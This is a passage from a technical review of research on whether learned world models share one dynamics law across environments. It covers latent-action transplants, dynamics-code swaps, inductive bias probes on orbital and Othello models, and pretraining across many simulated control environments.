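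They then extracted the latent transitions from a video of a rotating yellow apple and applied them to an image of a red one. The generated apple kept the red apple's texture and rotated like the yellow one, though it gradually became too bright. To measure such transfers, the researchers divided each generated frame's similarity to the target object by its similarity to the source object. The ratio was 3.2 for single steps and 2.5 when the model ran on its own predictions. For a version that kept appearance and change in one latent space, the ratios were 2.1 and 1.5, and texture from the source video leaked into the results. But the ratio mostly reflects appearance, and on a standard measure of structural similarity to the correct frame, the two versions scored almost the same for single steps (0.902 and 0.901).

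In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) carried out transplants between robots and people. They trained a world model on videos of human hands, a two-armed humanoid robot and a single robot arm. The model infers a latent action from two successive frames and uses it to predict the later one. For comparison, they trained a second model that receives the recorded movements instead of latent actions, with a separate encoder for each kind of body.

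When latent actions came from a video of the robot moving its hand up and to the right, the predicted human hand moved the same way. With codes computed from the recorded movements, the hands and grippers barely moved. In a two-dimensional map of 7,000 codes, the latent actions from the three datasets overlapped, while the codes for recorded movements formed a separate cluster for each dataset, which may explain the difference. These clusters stayed apart even with one encoder trained for all three datasets, so sharing a component does not guarantee a shared code. Maps of this kind can exaggerate gaps, and the transplants are a handful of examples judged by eye, but the two findings support each other.

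The difference also affected performance. Huang and colleagues adapted both models to a new robot and used them to choose between possible movements. As they added more kinds of body to the original training, the robot's success rate rose with the latent-action model and fell with the other, reaching 22% and 15% respectively after training on all three.

Both transplant studies infer the transition from frames that already show the outcome, which limits what they reveal about dynamics. Suppose a model watches a puck on table A and extracts the transition "lose a tenth of the speed". Applied to a puck moving at speed 1 on table B, this gives 0.9, but the correct answer is 0.7. The transplant would look successful because the motion matches its source, even though the prediction would be wrong. These studies do show that a model can describe changes in a common format. *LaWAM* (2026), another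 robot model, comes closer to a shared rule. The paper reports that one latent action produces coherent but different changes in different scenes and robots, much as the same push should move a puck differently on each table.

### Swapping only the dynamics code

For the puck, the direct test keeps the state and replaces only the dynamics code. The experimenter launches a puck at speed 1 on table A and lets the model compute its latent state. The experimenter then replaces A's dynamics code with one the model inferred from earlier slides on table B, and the model predicts without further observations. A simulated puck with the same position and speed on table B slows to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, and the model's predicted speeds should match. The reverse swap should give the speeds simulated on table A. Swapping in a code from a different episode on A should not change the predictions.

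Passing this test shows that the code controls the dynamics and that the two tables use compatible states. A network that stores a separate rule for each table could also pass, because a label for table B would select B's rule, as the swapped summary vectors did in Gibson and colleagues' transformer. The swap is decisive when the code comes from a table outside the training set, such as one with γ = 0.5. The table below gives the speeds that each kind of network would predict after three steps, starting from speed 1 on table A.

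| Network | Code from another episode on A | Code from B | Code from a new table with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law with friction as a parameter | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Two stored rules and a selector | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Friction held in the latent state, code ignored | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Transitions counted afresh from the context | Correct for speeds in the context | Correct for speeds in the context | Correct for speeds in the context |

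To tell the first row from the last, the researcher should launch the puck at speeds that did not occur in the slides used to infer the code.

The third row can occur because the latent state in a recurrent world model can itself accumulate information about friction, which would then conflict with a swapped code. A failed swap could therefore mean that information about friction is stored in two places, not that the rules are separate. Computing the latent state from as few frames as possible reduces this risk.

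The tables also have to behave differently in the situations being tested. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) warns that a code may add little information even when a benchmark varies its physical parameters. A puck at rest behaves the same on every table, so a swap would change nothing in that case, even in a perfect model. The researcher should first check in the simulator that the same starting states lead to different outcomes on different tables.

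No published study appears to have fully tested a large world model by inserting the dynamics code from one environment into a rollout of another and comparing the result with the first environment. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. It added an encoder to DreamerV3 that infers a dynamics code from a short window of observations and actions. Changing an entry of the code that represents gravity made objects in the predicted rollouts fall faster or slower. This is good evidence that the code influences the dynamics in the right direction, but altering one entry is not the same as swapping the whole code. In one version of the system, the code feeds directly into the transition rule. In the other, it enters only through DreamerV3's own encoder, so a swap would also change the state.

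Pinon and colleagues ran a version of this test by changing the codes in LeMémoire, a much smaller system. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) instead changes part of the latent state in a small model of two colliding objects, then lets the model's own dynamics continue from there. Making both kinds of edit in one model would show whether state and code can vary independently, as they must if the model has learned a single law.

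Some existing designs would make the swap easy. *PhysiCalWorld* computes its code once from a few exploratory actions and can hold it fixed for every step of a rollout, so a researcher could replace the code without changing the state. Yan and colleagues' model receives the context as a set of transitions rather than a single code. That set is separate from the situation the model has to predict, so one could replace the whole set with transitions from another environment.

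## What a model learns from a little new data

Researchers can test whether a network has learned shared dynamics by training it on a few examples of something new and checking how it generalises to other cases. If it has already learned a shared law, it should generalise well from those few examples. Unlike swapping a dynamics code, this test doesn't require researchers to find a code inside the network first.

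Suppose a network has learned to predict how pucks move on many tables, and a researcher now trains it to report how much speed a puck will lose in the next step. The correct answer is γv, where v is the puck's speed and γ is the fraction of speed lost per step on that table. A network with a shared law already has estimates of γ and v, so labelled examples from a few tables should be enough for it to answer correctly on the rest. A network that stores a separate rule for each table can't use examples from tables A and B to answer for the others. The examples need to come from several tables, because on table A alone "a tenth of the speed" fits every label as well as γv does, and even a network with a perfect law could learn an answer that is wrong elsewhere.

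### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general method. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave the choice open. The researchers define a world model as a function φ that assigns a state to every input. They then test whether a pretrained network learns new tasks as if the outputs depended only on that state:

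1. Create many small datasets, each with a different output that depends only on the true state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further from its existing weights.
3. Let every copy predict the output for the same held-out inputs.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Many functions fit a small dataset, so the held-out inputs have no single correct answer. The probe instead measures whether inputs in the same state get the same answer. When there are finitely many states and the outputs are 0 or 1, it gives two scores:

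R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m is a fine-tuned copy, and the probabilities are taken over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if the copies give the same output for inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high if they give different outputs for inputs with different states. Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

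For continuous outputs, the probe measures the average distance, across the copies, between the predictions for two inputs. It takes the same measurement for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the two measurements agree for every pair of inputs.

In Othello, the results depend on the new task. On a probe that gives each board a random label, a transformer pretrained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting the board state and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Knowing where the discs are does not help to predict a new board's random label, but it does help to tell which colour has more discs. The pretrained network learned the second task much better, with an accuracy of 95.6% compared with 75.4%.

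### A network that predicts planets

The orbital experiment by Vafa and colleagues is closer to the question of shared dynamics. They simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of them to predict the planets' next positions. Every system obeys Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance between them. The star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, so it plays the same part as friction does for the puck. On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stayed put.

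The inductive bias probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the orbit's state (relative position, relative velocity and the masses). Copies of the model fine-tuned on these datasets often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as labels. Its predictions for the remaining moments were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 systems, each with one star and one planet. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, to fit its predictions on each of five samples of test data, which they call galaxies. The last column below describes each formula over the simulated range, assuming masses are in solar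 units.

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Tends to grow with distance and shrink with the star's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) | Practically constant |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Oscillates rapidly with the planet's mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Oscillates with distance and the planet's mass |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Oscillates with the star's mass |

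From the oracle's predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

If a single law produced the network's predictions, any large sample of them should reveal it. If the network used one shortcut for small orbits and another for large ones, the formula inferred from its predictions would change with the mix of orbits in the sample. Vafa and colleagues therefore conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

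The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but not that it used different laws for different solar systems. The five galaxies are random draws of 1,000 moments from one pool of test data, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Neither the network nor the kind of solar system changed between draws, so the changing formulas must come from the regression. This can happen when no short formula fits the predictions and the regression ends up fitting noise. To show that the network used different laws, one would have to group the systems, for instance by the star's mass, and find formulas that agree within each group but differ between groups.

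The force test also requires the network to account for a planet's mass, m₁, which it cannot infer from the positions because m₁ barely affects the planet's orbit in these simulations. The force is proportional to m₁, which varies by a factor of 10,000. The fine-tuning data included two labelled moments from each test system, but the network would have had to memorise m₁ for every system. The oracle, by contrast, received the masses directly.

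Two other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. This removes the masses, but the predictions were still poor. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose motion does reveal both masses, and the program returned m₁/exp(r).

### Changing the network's design

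Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own token. At the start of training, such a network has no information about which bins are neighbours. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. In a simpler test with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this internal map followed

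1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. They argue that a network with a poor map cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute gravity. But the original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may have made up for much of the problem.

To fix this, the researchers used continuous coordinates instead of binned ones. At first this made long predictions unstable, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the context during training stopped the errors from building up, and the continuous version became more accurate than the binned one at every data size they tried.

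The length of the context determined which quantity a linear probe could read more accurately. With 100 past positions, the probe's R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. With two positions, it was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian, because the long-context network appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

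Whether a network fits ellipses, as Kepler did, or computes forces, as Newton did, is a different question from whether it shares dynamics across orbits. Fitting an ellipse is also one procedure with a few adjustable parameters, so a network that used it for every orbit would share dynamics without computing a force.

The new dataset also contains only one environment, because every planet orbits a star of the same mass. Two positions are enough to determine a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, just as two positions give the puck's speed but not the friction. The context length that produced the clearest force would therefore stop the network from adapting to different stars. The high score for force is also less surprising than it looks. A planet's acceleration is roughly

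(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

so a network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two has to compute something close to it.

Liu and colleagues identify plausible weaknesses in the original design, but they relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune their improved networks on a few forces, so it is unknown whether those networks would pass the original test.

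### Reading the force from a frozen network

Internò and colleagues argue that the test is at fault because fine-tuning damages the representation the test is supposed to examine. They repeated the orbital experiment, froze the pretrained transformer and fitted a linear probe to the internal states entering its tenth block. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
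|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Full fine-tuning changed the weights of the deeper blocks by about 10% and those of the early blocks by less than 2%. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the deeper blocks, but mass did not.

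This is good evidence that the pretrained network contained more information about force than the fine-tuned copies revealed. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe trained on 10,000 trajectories from the pretraining range, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which is like labelling pucks only on table A. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the value that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, and a higher rate could do more damage to the pretrained network. The use of a single mass does not explain the five strange formulas, however, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that network on stars of many masses.

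Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's readings gave, at best,

F ≈ 0.1/r² + a sine term

and Internò and colleagues treat the sine as residual noise. At ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the first term is only 0.001, so even a small sine term would swamp it. The formula also fails to multiply 1/r² by the star's mass, which is the parameter that differs between environments. It is therefore weak evidence that the network holds one law that it adjusts for each star. The orbital controls did not include an untrained network either, so some of the probe's advantage over the raw input could come from the architecture.

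Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of exploding stars, all the networks that Internò and colleagues tried predicted the next state badly, and a frozen probe's estimates of the total internal energy were off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network something it had not learned.

Vafa and colleagues ran one small test without changing any weights. They gave three commercial language models a prompt that included ten force values from each of five orbits, didn't explain what the numbers were, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the models date from 2025, and they were trained on text, so they are a poor substitute for a network trained on orbits.

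Together, the replies give reason to doubt that failing the fine-tuning test means the original network contained no law. They do not show that the original network used one law for every star, or that it could extend Newton's law from a few labels.

### New cities on a known map

Even when fine-tuning leaves a network's shared representation intact, new information may be stored outside it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, showed this with a map, which has no dynamics but has a hidden state that several tasks share. A small transformer learned to answer seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are, what angle three of them form, or whether two line segments cross. The network received the cities only as random ID numbers, without their coordinates. After training on all seven tasks, a plot of its internal states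 along their main directions of variation looked like a map of the world.

Learning tasks together helped during this initial training. The network could not learn the line-crossing task alone, but it did when trained on it together with any other task. Separate networks trained on two or three tasks each also developed similar internal states, even when they had no task in common.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 questions about them, all from one task. If all the tasks use the same map, a network that learns where a city is from one kind of question should be able to answer the other kinds. Fine-tuning on angles improved all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances improved only distances. The distance questions contained enough information to locate the new cities, since each city appeared in at least about 1,000 questions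 on average, and distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a fourth.

Adding distance questions to another task also made results worse. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to work as well as the better of its two tasks. Pairs that included distance did worse than that. After fine-tuning on them, a coordinate probe fitted to the original cities misplaced the new Atlantic cities by nearly ten times as much as it did after fine-tuning on other pairs. When Park included the Atlantic cities in the original training, the probe located them as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

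Park concludes that a network can use a shared representation to answer questions while gradient descent stores new facts outside it. Park's network is small, and the reason it failed with distances is unknown. Still, the same network passed or failed depending on which task supplied the new data, so one failed task cannot show that a network lacks a shared representation. Vafa and colleagues used 100 different functions, which protects against a single unlucky choice but not against a general tendency of fine-tuning to bypass what the network has already learned.

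### Pretraining on 80 environments

New data can also come from a new environment. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, collected 1.3 million recordings from 80 simulated control environments, where the simulated bodies have between three and 78 sensor readings. Their model, TrajWorld, is a transformer that treats each sensor reading and each motor command as a separate series of numbers, so it can handle any body. It receives no environment label, so it must infer from context what the numbers mean and how they affect one another.

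In one study, a model was pretrained without data from three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D), then fine-tuned on five datasets from each. In 12 of the 15 cases, it had a lower average error than the same architecture trained from scratch, and its advantage was larger when there was less new data. Pretraining made a group of simpler networks worse. These networks received every body's readings in one padded list, where the same position could hold a joint angle for one body and a speed for another, which may explain the result.

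In a separate test without fine-tuning, the researchers trained TrajWorld on pendulums under different strengths of gravity and tested it on strengths left out of training. They ran a similar test on Walker2D, varying friction, mass and other properties. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Forecast | Pendulum | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last state | 0.0013 | 0.017 |
| TrajWorld without history | 0.000017 | 0.0021 |
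| TrajWorld with history | 0.0000029 | 0.00072 |

History cut the error to about a sixth for the pendulum and a third for Walker2D, so the model was using it to adapt to the new physics. But even without history, the model achieved most of its improvement over the baseline of repeating the last state. That improvement must have come from regularities that hold whatever the gravity or friction, such as how position changes with velocity.

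The gains from pretraining could have a similarly simple source. Yin and colleagues found that TrajWorld's output layer had learned the order of the bins it uses for numbers, although its training objective treated them as unrelated categories. The model could learn that order from almost any collection of smoothly changing measurements. The researchers also removed the two datasets with bodies most like the test ones, and pretraining still helped, which they attribute to the diversity of the data. However, their data also came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has its own cheetah, hopper and walker, so bodies similar to the test ones may have remained.

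### Why pretraining speeds up learning

A pretrained model may learn a new environment quickly because the physics is the same as in its training environments, because it has better general features, or because it has become better at learning from context. General features include a sensible scale for numbers and a reliable way to read speed from positions. Learning from context need not involve physics. For example, Gibson and colleagues' transformer learned to predict new random chains that had no dynamics in common. The network that moved from mazes to furnished houses probably gained mainly from being better at learning from context. Practice with a common format may explain part of the benefit of joint training in text worlds.

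A researcher could separate the three explanations by pretraining networks on environments that look the same but have different dynamics. For the puck, this would take four networks with the same architecture, three of them pretrained with the same images, range of speeds and amount of data.

| Pretraining | What the network could gain |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| All tables slow the puck according to one arbitrary curve | General features |
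| Each table has its own arbitrary curve | General features and practice in learning from context |
| Each table follows v′ = (1 − γ)v with its own γ | General features, practice in learning from context and the shared law |

Each network would then receive a few transitions from a new table with γ = 0.5 and predict what happens at other speeds. Given a single transition from a speed of 1.0 to 0.5, the network that has learned the law can infer the friction and predict that a speed of 0.4 will fall to 0.2. The network trained on arbitrary curves has learned to use the transition, but one point reveals little about the rest of a curve. The gap between these two networks measures the benefit of the shared law, while the gap between the two networks trained on arbitrary curves measures the benefit of practice in learning from context.

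The arbitrary curves should be about as smooth as the real law and change the speed by similar amounts. Otherwise, the networks pretrained on them may do worse simply because their training was harder. The researcher should also run the comparison twice, first supplying the new transitions as context with the weights frozen, then fine-tuning on them. If the network pretrained on the real law has an advantage only when the weights are frozen, fine-tuning may be bypassing the law, as it bypassed Park's map.

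Yin and colleagues' experiment without the two datasets cannot replace this comparison, because the remaining environments still simulate moving bodies and so share much of the same mechanics.
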